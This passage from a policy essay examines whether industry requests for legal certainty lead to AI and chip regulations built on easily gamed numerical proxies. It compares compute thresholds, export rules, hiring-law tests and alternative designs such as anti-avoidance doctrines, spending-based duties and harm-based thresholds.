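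A clearer line makes it easier for a company to tell whether the law covers it. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, treats simplification as more precise regulation, not deregulation. Whether precision weakens a law depends on how easily a company can change the fact the line relies on. A chip designer can lower TPP only by giving up computing speed, but a Chinese company could have escaped the Semiconductor Industry Association's equally clear place-of-incorporation test by filing a few documents to incorporate elsewhere.

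Narrowing a law's scope doesn't necessarily make the law clearer, since a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is no easier to understand than one of 10²⁵. It can improve or worsen the fit between the law's scope and its purpose. Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ would probably improve the fit by releasing many models that are far behind the leaders, since the AI Act is meant to single out the most advanced ones. New York City worsened the fit when it deleted the words "or modify", because this released employers whose software had changed a recruiter's rating.

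A later start doesn't change the text, but the law does nothing about the risk until it takes effect. Delay does more harm when the proxy is becoming outdated. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of improvement, a developer could have matched a model at the AI Act's threshold with an eighth of the compute by the end of the two-year pause that European chief executives requested. The threshold would have become outdated just as fast without a pause, but with one it would not have applied during the two years when it fitted best.

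Companies often make these requests together, and the US Chamber of Commerce presented its drastic narrowing of New York City's test as a matter of certainty. Presenting a request that way may make it more likely to succeed. Stuart Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, examined how US agencies responded to comments on rules with large economic effects. The agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, and significantly less often when it asked for a substantive change.

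The difference has an innocent explanation, because an agency gives up little by clarifying a sentence. But it also rewards a company that can present a narrower scope as a clarification. An official can distinguish a request for clarity from a request for narrower scope by asking whether the company would accept an equally clear line that still covered it.

### Other reasons to choose a number

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it issued its 2022 chip rule without a public draft because it needed to act quickly. When a commenter complained that the agency had abandoned its practice of consulting first, BIS replied that it had historically published most of its rules without proposing them first, and that its 2018 statute allowed this. The need for speed explains why companies could not comment on the numerical thresholds beforehand, but not why BIS used them, since the government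 had controlled Nvidia's A100 chip two months earlier simply by writing to the company.

A better explanation for the chip rules is that officials needed a fact they could establish. BIS told commenters that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages civilian companies and the military to share technology, had made it much harder for the government and exporters to identify purely civilian sales. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed but not what its buyer will eventually do with it. A measurable speed would also help a prosecutor prove a breach in court, although BIS did not give that as a reason. The need for proof explains much less in New York City, where the department chose a test based on weights that few employers measure.

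A shortage of expert staff should lead an agency to use numerical thresholds for common cases and judgment for rare ones, as Kaplow's theory recommends. BIS's recent choices broadly fit this pattern, since it reviews H200 sales to China individually and applies a threshold to rented computing. New York City's choice does not fit. Its department complained of limited resources, but the test it had written takes more staff to enforce than one covering every tool that scores candidates.

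The wish to spare small firms best explains the cost and revenue figures in the frontier bills. Neither figure was meant to measure danger, so the mismatch between the figures and danger is deliberate, not a result of gaming. But this explanation overlaps with industry pressure, because trade associations and Andreessen Horowitz also argued on behalf of start-ups. The public record cannot show whether Wiener would have settled on the same figures without them.

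Some of the strongest support for computing thresholds came from people who wanted more regulation. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group concerned with AI catastrophes, co-sponsored SB 1047, which contained the 10²⁶ threshold from the start. The trade associations objected to that threshold. This is better evidence than any of the administrative explanations against the claim that industry pressure led to the choice of training compute as a proxy. It does not help explain why the performance clause was dropped.

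Legal drafting may also favor whatever officials can specify. *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis by Lake (2026), compared 326 position papers from the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI with the final AI Act. One group of papers, about 70 per cent of them from companies and business associations, emphasised proportionality, legal certainty and workable compliance. Themes that drafters could turn into duties and procedures matched the final text more closely than broad ethical or strategic claims did, whoever had raised them. If drafting does favor what officials can specify, a legislature could arrive at a measurable proxy without pressure from anyone. However, the study used simple keyword rules that classified only about nine per cent of the sentences, and a match between themes does not show who influenced whom.

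### Cases that run the other way

Some companies did not want a bright line. Anthropic preferred a general duty of care in California, and the European developers' allies preferred codes of conduct. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework, which gives it a great deal of certainty because it knows exactly what it promised. The public, however, cannot know in advance what any framework will contain. A company that wants predictability may therefore not need a numerical threshold.

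Such a framework can follow risk better than a fixed threshold, because a developer that discovers a new danger can revise the framework immediately. But the developer also decides how much danger is acceptable, so it can make an undemanding promise and keep it without redesigning anything.

In two cases, comments helped produce rules that were harder to game. One commenter told BIS that complexity led to mistakes and that simpler controls would better serve the agency's objectives. BIS then worked extensively with its technical advisory committees on new limits, and the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the resulting changes as intended to counter workarounds. The committees may deserve only part of the credit, since BIS did not say who suggested dropping the transfer rate.

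The other case is Treasury's strict count of the compute behind combined models, which followed a commenter's request. People who know how to redesign a product around a threshold also know which thresholds are easy to design around. An agency that shut them out to avoid capture would lose that knowledge.

### Research on business comments

US agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite written comments and then issue a final version, so researchers can compare the two texts. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) made this comparison for more than thirty federal rules issued between 1994 and 2001, which had drawn almost 1,700 comments. It found that business comments influenced the final rules and other comments did not. Business influence was also greater when businesses supplied a larger share of the comments.

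Companies can also lobby the White House budget office when it reviews an agency's finished draft. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules at this stage. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups had.

Later studies used software to analyse far more comments. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* describes research by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues on the rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation. They concluded that wealthier organisations had more influence. *Comments that Count* (2026) found a similar advantage for public companies that wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, about corporate governance rules. The SEC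 was more likely to cite their letters and to make material changes they wanted.

The largest of these studies of the SEC suggests that companies gain most before the public sees a draft. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, by Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, matched more than 65,000 letters to the questions the SEC asked about 417 proposed rules. Companies agreed with the proposed text 64 per cent of the time, and small investors 39 per cent. On the same question, a company was 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average letter writer to agree with the proposal, but the difference was only 1.2 points for provisions that the SEC went on to adopt. Companies that had met SEC officials were also about 7.2 points more likely to agree with the proposal.

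In the AI cases, a proxy that was already in the first draft could still be a response to earlier conversations, such as those BIS held with its advisory committees in 2022. Libgober (2023) points out that meetings leave few written records and often take place before an agency publishes a proposal, so comparing texts misses them. Libgober instead used public meeting logs to identify which companies had sought influence, and high-frequency event studies, which track a company's share price around an announcement, to look for signs that they had benefited.

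Downing and colleagues measured the SEC's agreement with companies, which does not show that companies influenced its decisions. The SEC might side with companies because their arguments are good, or because companies are more likely to write when they already like a proposal.

A rule may change after a comment period for reasons other than the comments. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) divided rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and matched comments to each one. Among 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 sets of rules, the agency revised 69 per cent of those that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 per cent of the rest. Most of the revised obligations had drawn no comments. Within any one set of rules, the effect of comments was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

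Agencies revise their drafts for many reasons, so New York City could have deleted "or modify" without any company persuading it to. An agency's citation of a comment is no better evidence that the comment influenced the rule. Fan and Yao cite work by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no corresponding change to the binding text.

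None of this research examined whether the changes made a rule easier to game. A legislature may instead weaken a rule so much that companies have little reason to game it, as in Colorado.

### What a systematic test would need

Nobody appears to have tested the industry-pressure thesis on AI rules in this way. The nearest attempt is *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026), which counted the sources cited in each of 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. That counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in their public comments. But many of the 40 proposals and requests never led to a regulation, so the researchers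 had no outcomes to use in testing influence.

Other studies of AI policy rely on what people say about influence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen identified agenda-setting as a means of influence, which happens before there is a draft to compare, and 13 identified advocacy. In 100 news articles, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 instances of mechanisms that can give companies control over regulation. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

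Testing whether demands for certainty systematically produce gameable proxies would require successive drafts of each law. Researchers could compare the drafts' coverage provisions, as Fan and Yao compared obligations, and record whether a standard had become a number and how easily a company could change its own figure. California's bills, New York City's rules, the EU guidelines and Treasury's investment rules all have public drafts. The 2022 chip rule and the rule on rented computing took effect without public drafts, so researchers could only compare them with later revisions.

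They would also need a record of who asked for what, and when, that covers meetings as well as letters and separates requests for a clearer line, a narrower scope and a later start. Federal lobbying reports would help only a little, because they list the agencies and subjects but not the wording a company wanted.

Six cases are too few to show whether industry pressure makes proxies fail, and they are not a random sample, since thresholds that work attract little attention. If proxies failed in 30 per cent of laws where nobody asked for certainty and in 50 per cent of laws where companies did, researchers would need about 93 laws of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Legislatures have probably not passed that many AI laws with comparable proxies. Counting separate provisions would give a larger sample, but provisions of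 the same law are not independent.

The hardest requirement is a measure of risk that does not depend on the proxy. For chips, researchers could time how quickly each product trains and runs a standard model. The H800 would then look much more dangerous than its transfer rate implied, and the H20 would look dangerous for running models but not for training them. For AI models, researchers could compare scores on tests of dangerous abilities with training compute. They would need to include the years before the law, because better training methods were already weakening the link between compute and ability, as Dean Ball's argument implies.

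For hiring software, they would need to test the tools themselves, including tools used by employers who say the law does not cover them. That would require those employers' cooperation or a legal power to demand access, and the employers with the worst results would have the most reason to refuse to cooperate.

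## Legal designs that combine certainty with attention to risk

Lawmakers can make a clear rule follow risk more closely in several ways. Each reduces certainty for someone, and the designs differ mainly in who loses it.

| Design | How the law follows risk | Who loses certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Number with exceptions | An agency covers some firms below the line or excuses some above it | Mostly firms near the line |
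| Unspecific criteria | Firms cannot tell which measure to game | Every firm that might be covered |
| General anti-avoidance law | Courts disregard steps that serve only to escape a duty | Firms that restructure |
| Review and updating | Lawmakers move the number | Everyone, at each revision |
| Duties on the company | Large developers answer for all their AI work | Few firms |
| Expected-harm threshold | Duties depend on estimated damage | Developers that have not yet tested their models |
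| Principles first, rules later | A regulator judges conduct until it knows enough to write rules | Covered developers, in the early years |

### A number with exceptions

The EU can designate a model below its computing threshold, and the 2023 chip rule made exporters notify BIS about chips just short of the main limit. Both powers reduce what a firm gains by stopping short. In the bunching model, a firm stops below the line when doing so costs less than the duties, *C*. If it expects the agency to cover it anyway with probability *q*, it saves only (1 − *q*)*C* on average, and the band of firms that stop short has a width of

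√(2(1 − *q*)*C*/*k*).

With the earlier figures of $1 million for *C* and 0.02 for *k*, the band is 10 wide if the agency never acts, about 7 wide if it catches half of these firms, and 5 wide if it catches three quarters. An agency that rarely uses its power therefore narrows the band only slightly.

The power to designate firms below the threshold works best when the agency examines what a firm can do. A firm that made up for reduced computing by other means then runs a high risk of designation, and one that really cut back runs a low risk. But firms that a pure threshold would have left alone now have to guess how officials will judge them. A rebuttable presumption preserves more certainty because it only lets firms above the threshold argue that the rules should not apply to them, but it does nothing about dangerous firms below it.

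An agency that stops one company's sales by letter, as the US government did with Nvidia's H20, could publish its reasons so that other companies can predict when it would do the same to them. But if those reasons named a particular memory bandwidth, chip designers would soon treat that figure as another threshold.

### Criteria that firms cannot predict

Some economists have argued for keeping criteria deliberately vague. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer modelled a worker with two tasks who knows better than the employer which one is easier. The worker puts too much effort into the easier task when the employer's weighting of the tasks is known, but spreads effort more evenly, as insurance, when it is not.

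Suppose a developer has $10 million to spend on safety. A point of testing costs $1 million and a point of security costs $1.25 million. If the regulator adds the points together, the developer buys ten points of testing and no security. Suppose instead that the regulator will grade only one of the two, chosen afterwards by coin toss. The same plan then scores either ten or zero, an average of five. Buying about 4.4 points of each guarantees a score of about 4.4, so a cautious developer will probably do that, and the public gets some security. A developer that doesn't mind risk will still buy only testing.

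Firms have less reason to game a rule when they do not know which quantity the regulator will measure. If BIS had left open whether it would judge chips by arithmetic speed, connections between chips or memory, Nvidia would have had less reason to give up one and improve the others, as it did with the H20. An unclear threshold for a single proxy does not have this effect, because a firm with an easy substitute can reduce the proxy until it is safe under any reading.

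The objection to secret criteria is that they are unfair. A company cannot comply with a test it has not seen, and officials can favor one company over another without anyone being able to prove it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from an advocacy group, reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Such criteria may be hard to game, but a developer whose release the government blocks cannot tell what to change.

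A regulator could meet much of this objection by publishing a list of possible tests and choosing among them later, as a teacher publishes a syllabus but not the exam questions. The worker in the economists' model knows what the two tasks are, so the model doesn't support hiding the whole list. Even with a published list, uncertainty exposes the worker to more risk for the same total effort.

### General anti-avoidance law

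American tax law supplements its detailed rules with a standard, the *economic substance doctrine*, which lets courts refuse a tax benefit even when the taxpayer has followed the text. The doctrine goes back to a Supreme Court case of 1935, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) explains that a transaction to which the doctrine is relevant passes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. The penalty is 20 per cent, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction, and good faith is generally no defence.

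The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) is the first federal appeals decision on the 2010 text. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, planned to sell its stake in a Belgian company to its own British parent in 2018. The 2017 tax law contained a gap that depended on who owned a foreign subsidiary on the last day of the tax year. The company used a series of internal transactions, which it called Project Soy, to create $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. It then treated its gain on the sale as a dividend, claimed a $2.4 billion deduction and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

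The government accepted for the appeal that Project Soy complied mechanically with the tax code. Liberty Global conceded that the first three of the project's four steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. In April 2026 a divided panel ruled for the government. A tax code with thousands of bright-line rules can therefore also include a general standard that covers schemes those rules do not list.

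The doctrine's record is much weaker if one counts the years before that case. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) hardly used the 2010 law for over a decade. In January 2011 a group of corporate tax lawyers sent the agency a 66-page letter urging it to restrict the law's use. That July the head of the IRS division for large businesses issued a directive requiring agents to analyse more than two dozen factors before they could ask a senior executive for permission to apply the doctrine. The division head had recently worked at a law firm that employed several of the lawyers behind the letter. One agent told ICIJ that IRS lawyers thought the approval process too burdensome to pursue. In April 2022 the agency removed many of the restrictions.

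ICIJ found that the directive copied three sentences from the lawyers' letter. Those sentences only describe the statute, so the copying shows that the drafters used the letter, but not that it persuaded them. Stronger evidence of its influence is that several of the restrictions matched the lawyers' requests. The IRS told its inspector general that it made the 2022 change because of its growing experience with the doctrine, and the inspector general found no preferential treatment of multinational companies. The two explanations are compatible. The IRS could not say in how many cases its agents had considered the doctrine, so nobody can measure how much avoidance it deterred.

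This history resembles the industry-pressure thesis, except that the standard's text did not change. Professionals who wanted restraint instead got procedures that discouraged officials from using the standard.

The doctrine also remains hard to predict. The statute applies only where the doctrine is "relevant", which the Tax Court treated as a separate question in *Patel*, a unanimous 2025 decision. The Tenth Circuit's panel found the doctrine relevant because Project Soy used the code mechanically to obtain a benefit Congress had not intended. McElroy, Forst and colleagues describe the conflict between the courts in *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine*, and Davis Polk, a law firm, complains that the decision gives no meaningful guidance. In August 2026 the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case. Judge Allison Eid dissented with two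 colleagues, arguing that the panel's test relied too much on courts and the government to provide clarity to taxpayers.

An AI law could contain a similar clause, under which officials would disregard any step that left a product's risk about the same and had no substantial purpose except to avoid the law. The clause would probably apply to the H800, because Nvidia slowed the chip's connections only to meet the export rule. It would also apply to a Chinese customer that rented 750 chips at each of four sites for no other reason. But it would not cover better training methods, which do the most to weaken computing thresholds, because a developer that trains a model with fewer operations saves money and so always has another purpose.

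A tax authority can recalculate a bill years later, but BIS cannot easily recover chips that have reached China, so for exports such a clause would work mainly through fear of penalties.

### Purpose clauses and faster updates

A clause stating a rule's purpose can also direct courts to interpret the rule in line with that purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends such clauses but acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether they work.

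One of the article's examples suggests a limit to purpose clauses. In 1992 Congress tried to control digital copying of music by regulating home recording devices, but its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. The record industry later sued the maker of an early MP3 player that copied files only from hard drives. The court recognised that a ruling for the manufacturer would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but still ruled that way because the text was plain. A purpose clause might have helped if the words had been ambiguous, but it is unlikely to persuade a judge to apply a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴.

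Lawmakers therefore need to change outdated numbers. At Epoch AI's estimated pace, the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, so a threshold that is right on the day of a review is too high by a factor of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

a year later. Annual review keeps the error modest, provided that somebody acts on the result. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that American agencies often treat compulsory reviews as "box-checking", although such reviews often work well in other countries. In the EU the Commission can act on a review itself, but in California only the legislature can.

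American agencies can sometimes skip the usual comment period and the 30-day wait before a final rule takes effect, as BIS did with its chip rules, but courts may reject this. In 2019 Treasury issued an immediate regulation to close the gap behind Project Soy, and the trial judge struck it down because Treasury had not invited comments first. The government still won, but only because it could also rely on the economic substance doctrine.

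An agency also needs legal authority to change a definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, another article from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses two obstacles in American law. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect Congress to clearly authorize major agency decisions. A legislature that wants fast updates should say which numbers the agency may change and for what reasons.

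### Duties attached to the company

Another option is to keep a numerical threshold but apply it to the developer instead of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample text that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Ball had already argued that computing thresholds were ineffective.

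They point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold. A spending test would cover the developer whichever of its models turned out to be dangerous. It would also spare regulators from deciding whether failed training runs count towards the threshold, or when an improved model becomes a new one. And it could reach dangers that do not come from any particular model, such as a laboratory that guards a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it.

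A company can predict its own spending more easily than a regulator's opinion of its model. A spending test also fits this purpose better than the $500 million revenue test in SB 53, because it covers a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no products to sell.

A developer might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Accounting may be the harder problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a count that covered only the final training run or left out discarded work. A company-wide total avoids most of that difficulty, but the sample text does not specify when a purchase counts. A developer that bought $3 billion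 of chips would be far over the threshold if it counted the full payment at once, but could stay below it by spreading the cost over five years, at $600 million a year.

The other weakness of Ball and Ramakrishnan's design is that it covers only the largest developers. If training methods keep improving, a company spending $100 million may build a model as dangerous as one that cost a leading laboratory billions a few years earlier. They accept that duties on the largest developers might then be inadequate, though they think such duties would still be necessary. They admit they have no very good answer for the other developers. Their design suits a period when the main dangers appear first at a few rich companies.

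### Thresholds based on harm

A law could instead impose duties once a model reaches a certain level of danger. The leading developers already publish such thresholds in their safety frameworks, but the thresholds differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three companies' frameworks treat cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on additional expected harm and OpenAI's on what the model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 had no cyber threshold.

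Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that every company would measure in the same way. For misuse, the unit is expected harm. For each type of attack they multiply the number of attempts in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success:

*E* = *N* × *P* × *h*.

The harm that a model adds is the total harm with its help minus the total without it. Suppose criminals attempt an attack 10,000 times a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed and each success costs $100,000. The total harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the total becomes $45 million, so the model adds $25 million.

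A further multiplier reflects how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, and restricted access counts for less. Open release can count for more because users can remove the safeguards. If the multiplier is 0.2 for restricted access and 2 for open release, the same model adds $5 million under restricted access and $50 million under open release. A $10 million threshold would cover only the open release, which is sensible because the danger depends on how the model is released.

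But nobody observes most of these quantities. The researchers chose the attack volumes, success probabilities and release multipliers in their cyber model themselves, as illustrations, and use scores on a simulated corporate network as evidence of a model's ability. These scores are a proxy for crime, as training compute is a proxy for ability, though they are more directly related to the danger. The baseline they use for global cybercrime damage is also uncertain, at about $500 billion a year with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised the damage by 1 per cent could therefore add anything from $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

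For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any minimum. For AI that automates AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and proposed a threshold based on whether progress speeds up beyond its previous trend. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no stable scientific consensus on managing these risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a developer's duties begin when it discovers a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one. A law can reduce this problem by using compute or spending as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler proposed for compute, and requiring every developer above the cutoff to test for dangerous abilities.

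### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments begin by requiring frontier developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping their systems safe and secure, and replace these with more specific rules as knowledge grows. Regulators and outside experts would closely supervise how companies follow the principles, and the government would urgently hire more expert staff. Some requirements could be specific from the start.

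Kaplow's theory supports this order. A rule is hardest to write when nobody knows which precautions work, and companies' early attempts to meet a principle produce some of that knowledge. Schuett and colleagues say their recommendation assumes, among other things, that safety practices are still immature, that companies' incentives differ from the public interest, that regulators are better at judging practices than prescribing them, and that frontier developers can handle uncertainty. They accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

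The weakest point may be that companies are self-interested and regulators are poorly informed. In the earlier example of bank capital, one large bank kept its capital low because it expected the regulator to avoid imposing a costly change later. A few large AI developers could do the same. If they know that current practice will become the rule, each has a reason to keep that practice cheap. Preventing this requires close supervision, which depends on staff that governments have not yet hired.

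*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends the principles-based approach for Britain. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that the three leading American developers have each retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, and it calls for enforceable rules instead. Britain's experience with finance gives another reason for caution. Its regulators had relied heavily on principles, and *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) cites the legal scholar Julia Black on how principles-based financial regulation retreated after the 2008 crisis.

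According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is studying a self-regulatory organisation that could write the later rules and would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a government supervisor and then the federal courts. Such a body could revise rules faster than Congress. It would also give the regulated companies a formal role in deciding when to replace a principle with a numerical threshold and where to set it.

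### If compliance becomes cheap

Simple rules are attractive partly because standards are expensive to follow. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) forecast in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI systems will perform many compliance tasks cheaply, such as testing other models, watching for incidents, tracking changes in the law and drafting reports. They expect some costs to remain, including those of human judgment, physical security and compulsory waiting periods.

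In the earlier break-even example, a rule cost $5 million to write and saved $250,000 each time somebody applied it, so it paid for itself after 20 applications. If AI cut the saving to $25,000, the rule would need 200 applications, and standards would become the cheaper choice in many more cases. But AI may also make rules cheaper to write and revise. If the rule cost $500,000 to write, it would again break even after 20 applications.

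Cheap compliance would remove the objection that detailed rules are a burden. A small company could follow a long table of thresholds as easily as a single number, so the forecast of cheap compliance supports more detailed rules at least as much as it supports standards. It would also make gaming easier, since software that can check a design against the rules can search for one that barely passes.

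Automating compliance would not provide certainty about a standard. A program might predict how a regulator would judge a safety plan, but the regulator could still disagree, and there are few past decisions about AI on which to base a prediction. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators approve particular compliance systems and presume that a company using one properly has complied. That would restore much of the certainty, but the system's output would become another proxy for compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that regulators would have to deny protection to companies that manipulated the system or gave it misleading information.

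They also propose an "automatability trigger", under which a law takes effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a law regulating the export of models that greatly help untrained people to engineer pathogens. It would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary determined that a tool could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, wrongly flagging at most 1 per cent of harmless models and missing at most 1 per cent of dangerous ones.

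Suppose companies ran 1,000 models through such a tool and five were dangerous. The tool would probably find all five, but at the permitted error rate it would also flag about ten harmless ones, which a human would have to clear. That is tolerable for a first check. Timing is a bigger problem. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous models might exist before the tool does, and companies would not know the starting date in advance. In 2026 EU legislators replaced a similar trigger for the high-risk duties with fixed dates.
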